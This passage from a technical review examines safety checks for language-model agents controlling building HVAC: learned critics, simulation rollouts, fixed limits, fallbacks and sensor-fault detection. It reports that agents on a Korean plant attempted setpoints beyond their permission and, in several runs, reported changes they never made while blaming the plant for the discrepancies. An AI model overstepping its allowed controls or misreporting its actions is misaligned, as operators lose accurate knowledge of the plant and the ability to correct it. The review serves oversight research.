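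The real critic was not that bad. Picking at random would have found the best command in about two of the 30 situations. When the critic compared two commands for the same moment, it was right 69% of the time. On average, the commands it chose scored 0.30 below the best available. If that loss were all electricity and occurred at each of the day's 120 commands, it would total about 3 kWh a day, which is most of the 3.7 kWh a day that TD3 saved compared with the rule-based controller.

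One likely cause of the errors is that the critic had learned from TD3's own commands, and the language model's commands were often unlike them. By the researchers' measure, 77% of the 470 cases were further from TD3's typical behaviour than 95% of a sample of TD3's own commands. The researchers don't claim to have shown that this difference caused the errors, but plain neural networks similarly misjudged unfamiliar commands in the simulated houses of Raisch and colleagues.

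A network that replaces simulation because it needs less computation can fail as a safety check in the same way. It can predict the day's temperatures very well on average and still misjudge whether a particular command, at a particular moment, will cross a limit. Shioda and colleagues recommend testing a critic on how it ranks commands for the same situation, using commands from the model it will judge. For a safety filter, the equivalent test would count how often the network passes a command when a full simulation shows a violation.

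### Fine-tuning on simulated results

After ruling out the critic, the researchers used rollout scores to train gpt-oss-20b, which is small enough to run on a building owner's computers. The model wrote 16 answers for each situation, the emulator scored the valid ones, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. Training ran for 200 steps, used 12,800 answers, and took 52 hours on one high-end processor.

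The training didn't work. On average, the model's commands scored about 0.49 below TD3's in the first third of training and 0.54 below in the last. Even the best of each 16 answers only roughly matched TD3. In the five-day test, the trained model used slightly more electricity than before training and kept both temperature and carbon dioxide within their limits less often. This was a single training run with one group of settings, so a longer run or more answers per situation might have done better. The same researchers had succeeded with this method on a simpler problem, scheduling a store of thermal energy, where working out the effect of a command takes only addition.

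They suspected that the small model couldn't predict what its commands would do, so they tested it. At each of 12 moments, they made two versions of TD3's command, one with a single part (the outdoor-air damper, the chilled-water valve or the fan) adjusted upwards and one with the same part adjusted downwards. The language model had to predict the temperature and carbon dioxide in every zone five minutes after each version. An answer counted as correct if it showed which version would lead to the higher value, by more than a small threshold.

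Without reasoning, GPT-5 was right in 37 to 98% of cases, depending on the effect tested. The small model was right in 0 to 2% of cases, both before and after training. It did worse than a coin toss because it mostly predicted the same result for both versions, and ties counted as errors. In one case, opening the outdoor-air damper from 0.147 to 0.422 lowered carbon dioxide in a zone by 63 ppm in the emulator, but the small model predicted 970.15 ppm for both settings. With reasoning, the small model was right in 42 to 60% of cases before training and 43 to 59% after.

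An agent that can't tell two commands apart can't check its own work, however careful its written reasoning sounds. GPT-5 did better. Before one command, it forecast 25.8 to 26.0 °C and less than 1,000 ppm in the first zone, and the emulator then gave 25.82 °C and 991 ppm. But it was only 37% accurate on one of the effects, which is too low for a safety check, and an agent's own forecast isn't an independent check. Shioda and colleagues say that a generated explanation shouldn't serve as the check.

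Both models date from August 2025 and have since been surpassed, so these scores don't measure how well current agents can predict. The lesson about the critic should remain relevant for longer. A better agent might help by proposing commands closer to those a critic has learned from, but someone would still have to test the critic's rankings.

### Giving an agent a simulator

*OptAgent* (Jiang, Xu and Dong, 2026) connects agents to BESTOpt, a physics-based environment that models a building together with its HVAC equipment, batteries, solar panels and grid connection. An orchestrator agent turns a request into a plan and divides the work among 11 specialist agents. The specialists use 72 software tools to change the simulated building, run the simulation and compare the results.

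In their example, a building manager asks how more efficient cooling equipment and a larger battery would affect the building, and then what effect also cooling it in advance by 2 °C for two hours would have. The agents ran three simulations. The new equipment cut the energy used for cooling by 8.4%, but the day's total cost rose by 19.5%, because the larger battery charged from the grid on a fixed schedule. Cooling in advance reduced that increase to 14.3%. This is a good use of a simulator, because each change looks sensible alone and the problem appears only when the whole system runs.

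The benchmark in the same paper measures something else. It has 53 requests, which the researchers ran with 25 combinations of language models and three ways of dividing the work, for 3,975 runs in all. Each run receives scores for choosing the right agents and tools, carrying out the steps in the right order and filling in the right values. The formula for tools is

accuracy = (expected tools that the agents used) / (expected tools)

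An extra tool call doesn't change this number, so an agent that did everything asked of it and also switched off a fan would get full marks. The paper's list of metrics names a stricter measure that would penalise extra calls, but the formula it gives does not. No score depends on what happens to the simulated building, so a dangerous request carried out correctly would count as a success.

The results still show some of the ways such systems fail. Half of the runs scored above 70% and 46% scored below 30%. A mistake in the early planning usually ruined everything after it. The models were small or old, from gpt-4o-mini down to one with 1.7 billion parameters, so the failure rates are out of date. Accuracy fell when specialists departed from the orchestrator's plan, most often by leaving out a tool. If that tool is the simulation, the check is skipped even though the plan included it.

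Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, gave language models a tool for searching a plant's operating journal while they diagnosed faults, but the models used it in only 4 of 80 trials. A simulation that serves as a safety check therefore has to run whether or not the agent asks for it. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes such a system for laboratory robots. Before any physical action, the controller copies the current state of the equipment and runs the agent's commands on the copy. That simulation tracks only discrete states, which is much easier than predicting heat and airflow, but requiring a simulated run before every physical action would suit buildings too.

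### Fixed limits on a live plant

Joo and Kim also let agents change setpoints on real equipment, an air-handling plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. It supplies very dry air to a test chamber, as industrial dry rooms require, and several research groups use it every day. A safety layer stood between the agent and the plant's controller. It used the same code in every run and made four checks in this order:

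1. Is this setpoint on the list allowed for the run?
2. Is the value within the permitted range?
3. Has a person changed anything on the plant recently?
4. Does the change satisfy the plant's own rules for automated changes? These set absolute limits, a maximum step, maximum changes per hour and in total, and a waiting time between changes.

If the command passed, the layer wrote the value to the controller, read it back and recorded it. It recorded refused commands too.

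In each run, the agent could change only one setpoint. In eight runs, it had to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber into a band from −24 to −21 °C, using a humidity setpoint that could range from 3 to 7%. The dew point, the temperature at which moisture starts to condense, is a standard measure of how dry air is. In six more runs, the agent had to warm the chamber by about 0.6 °C, using the temperature of the supply air. The researchers told the agents the goal but not which setpoint they could use or how far they could move it, so the agents had to find that out from the refusals.

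The layer refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. Fifteen of these named a setpoint that wasn't on the list, and 11 of the 15 were for the chilled water. Nine would have exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. During the runs, the plant's setpoints changed only through the layer.

The 41% refusal rate shows how readily an agent goes beyond its permission when it has a goal and knows which equipment affects that goal, not how many commands were dangerous. The plant's documentation advises adjusting the chilled water together with the supply air, so it was reasonable for an agent that didn't know the rules to try this. Some checks were never triggered. No command was refused for a value outside the permitted range, and no person changed the plant during any run, so the trial doesn't show how well the layer handles an agent and an operator working at the same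 time.

The agents reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs succeeded, 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command. Four of the six temperature runs succeeded, after about an hour. The other two started with the chamber unusually warm after a day of experiments. In one, the layer rejected five commands in a row, which ended the run after 41 minutes. In the other, the agent sent no command for three hours.

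### What agents report and what a read-back proves

In at least four of the 14 runs, the agent reported setpoint changes that it had not made. In the worst case, it issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, and for four of them it gave values that it had supposedly read back. Twice it found that the setpoint was still at its old value and attributed the difference to the plant.

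Joo and Kim tested two recent models. GLM-5.2, one of the largest models with downloadable weights, ran both tasks, and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol ran only the dew-point task. Joo and Kim compared the factual claims in the messages with the evidence that the agent had at the time. For GLM-5.2, 24 to 68% of the claims in a run had no support. The share was much lower, 4 to 19%, for gpt-5.6-sol, which took new readings from the plant at every turn. An operator who relied on its messages would still sometimes believe something false about the plant.

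The safety layer's log had the correct history because the layer wrote the log itself, without using the agent's account. For the same reason, the layer's read-back is more useful than a value the agent reports. If the layer writes 19 °C and then reads 19 °C from the controller, the controller held that value when the layer read it.

A read-back does not show what happens afterward. Another program or person can overwrite the value a minute later. Joo and Kim tested the agents' diagnostic skill on real incidents, one of which was a series of setpoint changes from outside the agents' server. The controller can also hold the right value while the equipment does something else. According to the plant's records, a status flag can report normal operation while the drying unit is in an abnormal cycle. Sometimes the difference between the command and the equipment's behavior is deliberate. In the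 Tokyo emulator, a zone damper never closes below 0.40 while the air handler is running, so a command of 0.10 has the same effect as 0.40.

Reading a value back from the controller's memory immediately catches a failed write or a broken connection, but a matching value does not show that warm air has reached the room. To find out whether a command worked, the software has to check the valve position, the supply air temperature and eventually the room temperature, all of which take longer to respond than the controller's memory.

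### A fallback for invalid answers

Bhatt, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ThermoLLM*, deal with the case in which an agent gives no usable answer. Their agent controls a simulated office with five zones. Every 15 minutes it plans a heating and a cooling setpoint for each zone over the next 75 minutes, and the system applies only the part of the plan for the first 15. The software accepts the plan if every pair of setpoints meets three conditions:

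12 ≤ heating ≤ 23.25 °C

23.25 ≤ cooling ≤ 30 °C

heating < cooling

The third condition is meant to stop the building from heating and cooling at once, but it is almost redundant here because the ranges already keep the heating setpoint at or below 23.25 °C and the cooling setpoint at or above it. Within those ranges, the condition fails only when both setpoints are exactly 23.25 °C.

If any value is missing or invalid, the software rejects the whole plan and switches immediately to a rule-based fallback controller. It also switches if the connection to the language model fails. It doesn't ask the agent to try again, which avoids a delay and a possible series of bad answers. The fallback's setpoints must meet the same conditions.

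The fallback took over in about 0.07% of steps, or roughly once every two weeks. The agent ran on GPT Sol-6, the paper's name for a model newer than GPT-5. Its energy use was also consistent, varying by less than 1% across five repeated weeks of simulated June weather in Arizona. These results are encouraging for anyone worried about malformed output.

A command can be accepted without being a good one. A heating setpoint of 12 °C with a cooling setpoint of 30 °C passes all three conditions, even on a working day in January. In the simulated weeks, the fallback rarely intervened, yet indoor conditions were outside the comfort range for between 5 and 21% of the occupied time, depending on the city and the season. Some of that discomfort was deliberately accepted to reduce energy use, and the agent balanced the two better than the other four controllers in the study. But a low fallback rate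 only measures how often the agent follows the format and stays within the ranges, which are wide enough to make that easy.

### Slow effects and combined effects

Fixed limits need no model of the building while they run. They work from the first day, take almost no time to check, and are easy for an engineer to read. But choosing them well requires knowing how the building responds. On the Korean plant, the chamber warms by 0.15 to 0.2 °C for each degree that the supply air warms, so the 3 °C limit on total change lets the agent change the chamber temperature by only about 0.5 °C. The researchers could know this only because they had measured the plant's response.

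Like the hotel system's limit on valve movement, limits on single commands miss effects that build up slowly. When the example room is at 22 °C, with 0 °C outside and no disturbance, 2.2 kW of heating holds it steady. The rules allow any power from 0 to 3 kW and a change of up to 0.5 kW at a time, so a command to lower the heating to 1.7 kW passes. If the agent then does nothing more, the room falls below 20 °C after 10.25 hours.

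A rollout can catch this if it simulates far enough ahead. The room is still at 21.1 °C after four simulated hours, so a four-hour rollout would also pass the command, but a twelve-hour one would reject it. The alternative is to repeat a shorter check every 15 minutes. The repeated checks must run on a timer, because a filter triggered by commands does not run when the agent stops sending them, and the agent on the Korean plant once sent none for more than three hours.

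Combined effects are even harder to check with fixed limits. The Tokyo office has seven settings, and even ten values for each would make ten million combinations. Separate ranges for each setting can't account for a low fan speed that is acceptable with one damper arrangement but harmful with another. Joo and Kim avoided the problem by allowing only one setpoint per run, but this also prevented the agent from making the coordinated change that the plant's documentation recommends. A simulator needs no special provision for combinations because it calculates the whole system at once.

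Errors in the simulator then carry over to the check. If the model of the example room doubled the heater's effect, it would predict that 1.7 kW warms the room from 22 °C, and the check would pass the command even with a twelve-hour rollout. A limit on how far the heating may drop below the level that last held the room's temperature steady would not depend on that prediction.

It therefore makes sense to use both checks, with the limits first because they take little computation, then a rollout for the commands that pass, and a fallback controller if a command fails either check. Shioda and colleagues outline a similar supervisor but haven't tested it. It would also reject old or faulty sensor readings, compare each command with the measured response of the equipment, and switch to a controller already validated for the site when the agent's answer is late. In their five-day comparison,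 they used rollouts only for training, and only the parser and the permitted ranges checked the language model's commands before they reached the emulator. Joo and Kim's layer has run on real equipment, but it has no simulation. The limits should stay in place even when a good simulator is available. If the simulator on a plant like Joo and Kim's wrongly passed a series of increases, the limits would still stop the agent after a total change of 3 °C.

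## What sensor error does to a check

A check uses current sensor readings to predict what a building will do next. If a reading is wrong, even a perfect model gives a wrong prediction.

### How building sensors go wrong

Averaging removes most noise, which is random scatter around the true value, but other errors last longer. *Development of FDD-ON* (2026), a vocabulary of faults in ventilation equipment, distinguishes bias (a constant error), drift (an error that grows over time) and freezing (a reading that stays the same while the true value changes). In *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2021) cite a figure that puts bias and drift at more than 25% of faults in the terminal boxes that control each zone's airflow.

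The best field measurements of sensor error are for carbon dioxide sensors, which many buildings use to decide how much outdoor air to bring in. Fisk, Faulkner and Sullivan tested 44 of them in nine commercial buildings and found errors that were sometimes hundreds of parts per million. A sensor that reads 300 ppm too low would show 900 ppm in a room at 1,200 ppm, so the room would appear to meet a 1,000 ppm limit. Fisk, Sullivan and colleagues (2010) later studied 208 sensors in 34 buildings in *CO2 Monitoring for Demand Controlled Ventilation in Commercial Buildings*. Fisk, Mendell and colleagues (2012), in *Demand Controlled Ventilation and Classroom Ventilation*, concluded that the common single-location sensors are often too inaccurate to control ventilation effectively.

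An accurate sensor can also be in the wrong place. *Results from Field Testing of Air Handling Unit and Variable Air Volume* (Schein, Bushby and colleagues, 2003) describes an air handler in a California office building that was drawing in only outdoor air, yet the air inside it measured about 3 °C warmer than the outdoor reading. The outdoor sensor was on the roof, far from the air intake, and the staff had no way to move it.

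Delay also causes error, because the building changes before the reading arrives. The example room can warm or cool by at most 0.43 K in a 15-minute step under the conditions its proof covers, so a reading one step old is off by at most that much.

Finally, someone can falsify readings on purpose. Xu and colleagues point to known vulnerabilities in BACnet, the most widely used communication protocol for building controls. An attacker can choose the size and timing of the error, so statistics about ordinary faults don't bound that error.

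### The same wrong number in the controller and the check

In the earlier example, the room was at 20.05 °C with 0 °C outside, and the safety filter raised the AI's 1 kW of heating to about 2.1 kW. If the sensor reads 1 K too high, the AI and the filter both start from 21.05 °C. When the AI proposes 1 kW, the filter predicts 20.85 °C in the worst case and passes the command, but the real room could drop to 19.86 °C. While the fault lasts, the filter keeps the reading above 20 °C but the room only above 19 °C.

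The control loop also removes the most obvious sign of the fault. If the setpoint is 21 °C, the loop adjusts the heating until the faulty sensor reads 21 °C, and the room settles at 20 °C. A check that later compares the reading with the setpoint finds nothing wrong.

*BRICK-Automated Virtual Temperature Sensors for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Discrimination* (Chahine and Noura, 2026) shows the same effect in a simulated air handler. It uses a public benchmark dataset in which the sensor that measures supply air (the air sent to the rooms) reads 2 or 4 °C too high or too low. The sensor's readings stay in their normal range because the controller moves the cooling valve to keep them there.

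### How large a bias can hide

Another way to find the error is to compare each reading with a physical model's prediction. The difference is the residual. The heat balance determines how much we can learn from a residual.

Suppose the sensor reads y = T + b, where T is the true temperature and b is a constant bias. Replacing T with y − b in the heat balance gives

C dy/dt = u − UA(y − T_out) + d + UA·b

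This is the original equation with one extra term, UA·b. If the sensor reads high, the room is colder than the reading and loses less heat than the model calculates. The difference looks like heat from a small source that does not exist.

In the example room, UA is 0.1 kW/K, so a 1 K sensor bias looks like 0.1 kW of heat, about as much as one person gives off. The model allows for ±0.5 kW of unmeasured heat, d. If d is zero, a steady bias of up to 5 K fits within that allowance. If a constant draught is removing 0.5 kW, the bias can reach 10 K before the residual looks abnormal. Better insulation makes the bias harder to detect, because a smaller UA turns the same bias into less apparent heat.

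More computing power doesn't remove this limit. For example, one room is at 21 °C and has an accurate sensor and two people who together give off 0.2 kW of heat. A second room is empty and at 19 °C, and its sensor reads 2 K high. Both sensors read 21 °C now, and under the same weather and heating they give identical readings at every later step. No algorithm that has only the readings, commands and weather can tell the rooms apart, even though the second room is outside the safe set.

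A sudden error is much easier to find. If the bias jumps from zero to 1 K between two readings, the residual for that step is about 1 K, while the ±0.5 kW allowance accounts for only 0.0625 K. The room's temperature can't change that fast. After that step, however, the 1 K bias adds only 0.0125 K to each residual, so software that ignores the jump as a glitch may not detect the error later.

Drift doesn't produce even that one large residual. A sensor that drifts by 1 K a day, which is very fast, adds about 0.01 K of error per step. With d at zero, the residual stays within its allowance until the error reaches about 4.2 K, on the fifth day.

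A frozen reading can also pass the test. Suppose the gradual heating policy from the earlier proof controls the room, and the sensor freezes at 21 °C. The policy then supplies a constant 2.25 kW. When it is −5 °C outside, a room at 21 °C would lose 2.6 kW, and the allowance for unmeasured heat easily covers the 0.35 kW difference. The real room cools towards 17.5 °C and drops below 20 °C after 6.75 hours. A simple test for values that never change could catch this fault, unless the sensor rounds so coarsely that readings from a working sensor also repeat for hours.

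Noise makes the test less sensitive. If each reading can be wrong by ±0.1 K at random, the threshold for a single step has to rise from 0.0625 to 0.26 K to avoid false alarms. With d at zero, a steady bias of over 20 K could then go undetected. Averaging the residuals over a day or so removes most of the noise and brings the largest undetectable bias back down to about 5 K. Averaging can't lower it further because it can't distinguish a constant bias from a constant source of heat.

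Knowing more about d improves the test. If d stays within ±0.1 kW in an empty building at night, the test can detect any steady sensor bias above 2 K. This requires an accurate UA, because an error in UA also looks like extra heat. Timing also matters. *Indoor thermal comfort management* (2025) notes that a model can detect a fault only if the fault changes how the building behaves, so a broken window goes unnoticed when the indoor and outdoor temperatures are equal.

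### What a known error bound restores

If the engineer can't detect the error but knows its maximum size, the guarantee can still hold. Suppose regular calibration shows that the example room's sensor has a steady error of no more than 0.5 K. A filter that keeps the reading between 20.5 and 23.5 °C then keeps the room between 20 and 24 °C.

The filter also has to allow for the apparent heat, so the range for d grows from ±0.5 to ±0.55 kW. Holding the reading at 20.5 °C in the worst case takes 0.1 × (20.5 − T_out) + 0.55 kW, which the heater can supply only if the outdoor temperature is −4 °C or higher. The same calculation at the top of the band gives a maximum outdoor temperature of 18 °C. The sensor error therefore reduces the temperature band by a quarter and the range of allowable outdoor temperatures by a degree at each end. If the error can change from one reading to the next, the filter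 has to start each prediction from both the coldest and the warmest temperature that the reading allows.

With a sensor error of ±2 K, the permitted band for readings shrinks to a single point, 22 °C, and the guarantee is lost. If the error has no bound, no reading can guarantee the room's temperature, since the room could be at 15 °C while the display shows 22 °C. For carbon dioxide, readings from a sensor with a ±300 ppm error would have to stay below 700 ppm to guarantee a 1,000 ppm limit, which takes much more outdoor air and energy.

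### Wrong decisions with small effects

Some sensor errors do little harm. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (Saad Saoud, 2026) simulated 20 zones for 30 days with a controller that increases ventilation when measured carbon dioxide reaches 1,000 ppm. A second controller applied the same rule to the true values. The two controllers' decisions differed 2.59% of the time with ordinary sensor noise and drift, and 7% of the time with eight times the drift. Average air quality, energy use and comfort barely changed in either case.

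Many disagreements occurred close to the threshold, where ventilating 15 minutes early or late makes little difference. Unnecessary and missed interventions also roughly balanced. The drift was a random walk with an average of zero, so some sensors read high while others read low. Saad Saoud warns that a persistent bias, which he didn't test, could do more damage. Carbon dioxide was an insensitive outcome measure because it exceeded the limit 41% of the time under the oracle and 48% with no control, which left little room for a sensor fault to make it worse. Averages over 20 zones and 30 days can also hide a zone that did much worse.

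The study also tested smoothing, a common remedy. Using the median of the last three readings raised disagreement with the oracle from 2.59% to 6.31%, because it added about half an hour of delay. A more elaborate controller that also rejected implausible values and jumps did no better than smoothing alone.

### Second sensors and better estimates

A second sensor in the same room can reveal a bias that the heat balance can't. If the two disagree, their readings don't show which one is wrong, but a filter can still keep the room safe as long as at least one is accurate to ±0.5 K. It does this by using the lower reading for the lower limit and the higher reading for the upper limit. If the readings differ by 2 K, this leaves an operating range of only 1 K, and at 3 K it leaves none. With three sensors, the middle reading is accurate as long as no more than one has failed.

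This protection depends on the sensors failing separately. Two sensors above the same printer will give matching readings that are both wrong. Mattera, Quevedo and colleagues (2018), in *A Method for Fault Detection and Diagnostics in Ventilation Units*, add that duplicate hardware costs money and takes up space. They propose virtual sensors, which use a physical relation to calculate a second value for a quantity from other readings, so no duplicate device is needed.

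State estimation combines each new reading with the model's prediction. In the example room, an estimator that moves its prediction 20% of the way towards each reading would cut random noise by about two thirds, but its estimate would still contain about 95% of any constant bias. An estimator can treat the bias as another unknown, but, like the residual test, it then needs a second sensor or reliable information about d to separate bias from heat.

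### Balance rules for air handlers

Air handlers are easier to check than rooms because they have several temperature sensors along one stream of air. Outdoor air mixes with air returning from the rooms, passes over the heating and cooling coils, and goes through a fan to the supply duct. Conservation of energy limits which combinations of temperatures are possible.

House and Vaezi-Nejad, in *An Expert Rule Set For Fault Detection In Air-Handling Units*, turned these limits into rules, and researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested them in buildings. The set is called APAR (air-handling unit performance assessment rules) and has 28 rules. Software uses the commands to the valves and dampers to work out whether the unit is heating, cooling with outdoor air or cooling with chilled water, then applies the rules for that mode. Three of them show the idea,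 with ε as the allowance for sensor error:

- The mixed air can't be warmer than the warmer of the two streams that form it, or colder than the colder one, by more than ε.
- When the unit takes in only outdoor air, the mixed and outdoor temperatures must agree to within ε.
- When both coils are off, the supply air must match the mixed air plus the fan's heat, usually about 1.1 °C, to within ε.

Whether a rule detects a sensor fault depends on the size of the fault and on what the unit is doing. Suppose the return air is at 22 °C, the outdoor air is at 2 °C and the mix is 20% outdoor air, which puts the mixed air at 18 °C. If the mixed-air sensor reads 3 °C high, it shows 21 °C. This is still between the outdoor and return temperatures, so the rule that checks for that doesn't trigger. Another rule calculates the share of outdoor air from the three temperatures and gets 5% instead of 20%,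 but the recommended tolerance is 30 percentage points, so it doesn't trigger either. On a mild day, when the unit takes in only outdoor air, the same sensor disagrees with the outdoor sensor by 3 °C, and the second rule in the list detects the fault.

Schein and colleagues analysed data from a federal office building, a restaurant and two campuses, using APAR for the air handlers and a separate method for the terminal boxes. They found at least one fault at every site, and many of the faults had nothing to do with sensors. An operator had set one supply temperature to an unreasonable 7 °C, and a badly programmed unit heated air while its damper was fully open to the outdoors. APAR also detected the misplaced roof sensor, but the rule that flagged it had four possible explanations (a fault in either sensor, a leaking damper or a failed actuator), and the staff had to investigate to find the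 right one. The tests couldn't show how many faults the rules missed, because nobody knew the true state of the equipment.

*Results from Field Testing of Embedded Air Handling Unit* (Schein, 2006) describes the next stage, which put the rules inside commercial controllers at eight sites. The recommended ε is 2.0 °C, and a violation has to last an hour before it raises an alarm. Schein chose these settings to limit false alarms, even if that meant missing some real faults, because maintenance staff stop trusting a system that raises too many false alarms. The settings suit maintenance, but a safety proof needs a tighter bound, because an error of 2 °C would use up the entire band in the example room.

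### Comparing every sensor with the others

Chahine and Noura tested one energy balance, the equation for the mixing box, on the days with a biased supply temperature sensor. It did no better than guessing at separating faulty days from healthy ones. The equation contains only the outdoor, return and mixed temperatures, so it can't detect a bias in the supply sensor. Chahine and Noura nevertheless treat the result as evidence against single physical balances. The APAR rule for times when both coils are off includes the supply temperature, so it should catch a bias of 4 °C whenever the unit cools with outdoor air alone. A bias of 2 °C would reach the rule's threshold but not exceed it.

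Their own method compares each indoor temperature sensor's reading with a prediction based on the rest of the equipment's data, using a model trained on fault-free data. The software identified which sensors to use from a building description in a standard format called BRICK. When the supply sensor had a bias, its own readings looked normal, but their correlation with the mixed-air readings changed from −0.33 without a fault to +0.96 when the supply sensor read 4 °C low.

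The method flagged 83% of days when the supply sensor read 2 °C high, 98% when it read 4 °C high, and every day when it read 2 or 4 °C low. It flagged no fault-free days. But for the 2 °C errors, it ranked the mixed-air sensor, which was working correctly, as the most likely to be faulty. It also distinguished sensor faults from stuck valves and dampers by checking whether the equipment had moved to its commanded position.

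These results all come from simulation, and the tests covered constant errors but not drift. The models also need a fault-free period to learn from. If a sensor has read 2 °C high since installation, the models learn that error as normal. In a second system, every day with a biased room sensor scored as more abnormal than every fault-free day, but a return-air sensor there measured the same air, so the software in effect had a duplicate sensor.

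### Recalibrating a sensor in place

Once the software has estimated a sensor's bias, it can subtract that bias from the readings. Chahine and Noura review several methods that do this without removing the sensor. One used a neural network and Bayesian statistics to correct a 2 °C error in simulated data to within 0.2 °C. Correcting several faulty sensors at once is harder, because each one distorts the evidence about the others.

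A more direct approach, also in their review, is to bring in a trusted instrument. In a system called FADED, a technician spends 30 minutes taking reference measurements with a Bluetooth thermometer and a wireless airflow meter. On data from a real building, FADED classified zone temperature faults correctly 99.57% of the time. This approach takes labour and a site visit, but the reference measurements don't depend on the building's own sensors, models or history. Such measurements can supply the error bound that a guarantee needs, plus an allowance for how far the sensor may drift before the next visit.

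### Fault-tolerant control since 2021

Fault-tolerant control is meant to keep the building comfortable while a sensor is wrong. The 2021 framework from Xu and colleagues was an early version for learned controllers. One neural network predicts the current temperature from the last 20 minutes of readings and commands. A second network compares the prediction with the raw reading and passes the more believable one to a reinforcement-learning policy.

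They tested it on simulated buildings with one and four zones, in August weather, with a comfort range of 19 to 24 °C. In the first fault pattern, each one-minute reading had a fixed chance of being replaced by a random value between 10 and 40 °C. In the second, a fault had a 10% chance of starting at each step and lasted up to five steps. The table shows the percentage of time that temperatures were outside the comfort range. For the four-zone building, it shows the percentages for the lowest and highest zones.

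| Building and fault | Ordinary learned controller (%) | Fault-tolerant version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One zone, no faults | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| One zone, 80% of readings random | 11.19 | 0.20 |
| One zone, five-step faults | 4.17 | 1.87 |
| Four zones, no faults | 0–1.42 | 0.07–1.59 |
| Four zones, 80% of readings random | 36.4–59.56 | 0–4.06 |
| Four zones, five-step faults | 18.08–43.19 | 1.12–18.09 |

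These were large improvements, although energy costs in the four-zone building rose by 24% when 80% of the readings were random. The faults were also the easiest kind to recognise. If a room is at 22 °C, about 93% of random values between 10 and 40 °C are wrong by more than 1 K, and the room can't change that much in a minute. The results got worse as faults lasted longer, and the longest lasted only five steps. A bias that lasts for months would fill the predictor's history, so the prediction and the raw reading would both be wrong. Xu and colleagues cite bias and drift as common faults, but their experiments include neither.

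The 2026 studies cover part of that gap. Chahine and Noura detect constant biases but don't change the control. Saad Saoud's fault-aware controller acts on the readings but brought no benefit under random drift. Neither study tests a controller that detects a lasting bias and then keeps the rooms within their limits.

### When the model and the sensors agree and are both wrong

Retraining a learned model can hide a sensor fault. If engineers retrain the model on records from a sensor that reads 2 K high, it learns to predict the high readings. The residual then returns to normal, and the check no longer detects the fault.

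*BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) guards against this in a simulated water treatment plant by adding a separate mass balance, which requires the change in a tank's contents to equal inflow minus outflow. If the learned model matches the sensors but the balance fails, the readings are suspect and the model has learned the error. If the balance holds but the model suddenly stops matching the sensors, the fault is more likely in the model.

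A similar check in a building could compare the heat that leaves the hot water in a coil with the heat that the air gains. The comparison is useful only if it includes measurements that the model and the suspect sensor don't share. It also has to tolerate more error than a check on a tank does, because buildings exchange unmeasured heat and air through walls and gaps. It can't stop an attacker who understands the equation. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that someone who falsifies the sensor readings and the command records together can make the mass balance add up.

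## What happens when the model differs from the building

Even with accurate sensors, a safety filter can let a harmful command through if its model differs from the real building. This difference is called model mismatch. Some of it exists from the day an engineer fits the model, and the rest develops as equipment ages and people change how they use the rooms.

### Where mismatch comes from

A model with the right equations can still have inaccurate parameter values. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* describes two fits of the same simple RC model to the occupied house in Indiana where a rule barred setpoints below 17 °C. One fit was done by hand for the predictive controller, and the other was done automatically for the learning controller. The hand-fitted model has a resistance to outdoor heat flow of 2.04 °C per kilowatt. The automatically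 fitted model has a resistance of 1.07, so in that model the house loses heat almost twice as fast. It also puts the heavy parts of the building at 26.25 °C instead of 20.6 °C, and the extra warmth offsets part of the loss.

These differences can cancel out, so a test in mild weather would barely distinguish the two models. Leaving aside sunlight and other heat gains, which the models treat differently, both predict that holding the house at 20 °C takes about 5.3 kW when it is 8 °C outside. At −10 °C outside, one predicts about 14 kW and the other about 22 kW.

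Mismatch also comes from physics that the model leaves out. The example room has no windows that open. A gap that lets in 150 cubic metres of outdoor air an hour removes about 0.05 kW per degree of difference between inside and outside. With the room at 20 °C, that is 0.5 kW when it is 10 °C outside, which uses up the whole allowance for unmeasured heat, d. At −5 °C outside it is 1.25 kW, two and a half times the allowance. In summer, a cooling coil uses part of its capacity to condense moisture, so a model that tracks only temperature will overestimate how fast the room cools.

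A model that was once correct can become inaccurate as equipment wears. Filters clog, pumps weaken and scale builds up in heat exchangers, so the same command delivers less heat. Even when all the equipment is new, a local control loop can do something different from what the AI ordered. A change in use, such as turning a storeroom into a computer room, can also put the disturbances outside their assumed range. The classroom models of Zhan and colleagues became less accurate when only the heating schedule changed.

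### A heater that delivers 20% less

Suppose the example room's heater has worn, and delivers only 80% of the power that the controller commands. Its real maximum is 2.4 kW instead of 3 kW. With a draught removing 0.5 kW, 1.9 kW is left to replace the heat that escapes. Holding the room at 20 °C then requires

0.1 × (20 − T_out) ≤ 1.9

so the outdoor temperature must be at least 1 °C. The original proof covered outdoor temperatures down to −5 °C. Nothing in the proof has changed, and the filter still calculates with 3 kW. On a −5 °C night with the worst draught, a room that starts at 22 °C drops below 20 °C after 5.75 hours at full power and keeps cooling towards 14 °C.

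In milder weather the same fault is almost harmless. In the earlier example, at 20.05 °C inside and 0 °C outside, the filter raised the AI's command to about 2.1 kW. The worn heater delivers only 1.7 kW of that, and in the worst case the room ends the step at 19.95 °C. The filter then responds to the lower temperature by raising the command again. As long as it is at least 1 °C outside, this correction keeps the room within 0.08 °C of the limit. Feedback can compensate for the wrong model only until the heater reaches its maximum power.

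The fault is also hard to detect. The missing heat has the same effect on room temperature as a draught, and for any command up to 2.5 kW it is no more than the 0.5 kW that the model already allows for. At full power the shortfall is 0.6 kW, which a residual test could detect in an empty room with accurate readings, but one person in the room gives off enough heat to hide the shortfall. A heat meter would detect the fault directly, but few rooms have one.

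### Commands and their execution in an Indiana house

The Indiana trial shows what happens to a command on its way to real equipment. The 208 m² house dates from the 1920s and has a heat pump with electric backup heating. Predictive control alternated with the existing control in early 2023, and the learning controller ran from 23 January to 23 February 2025. After the researchers removed days with too little data or with communication problems, the predictive and learning controllers had 23 days each, and the existing control had 65.

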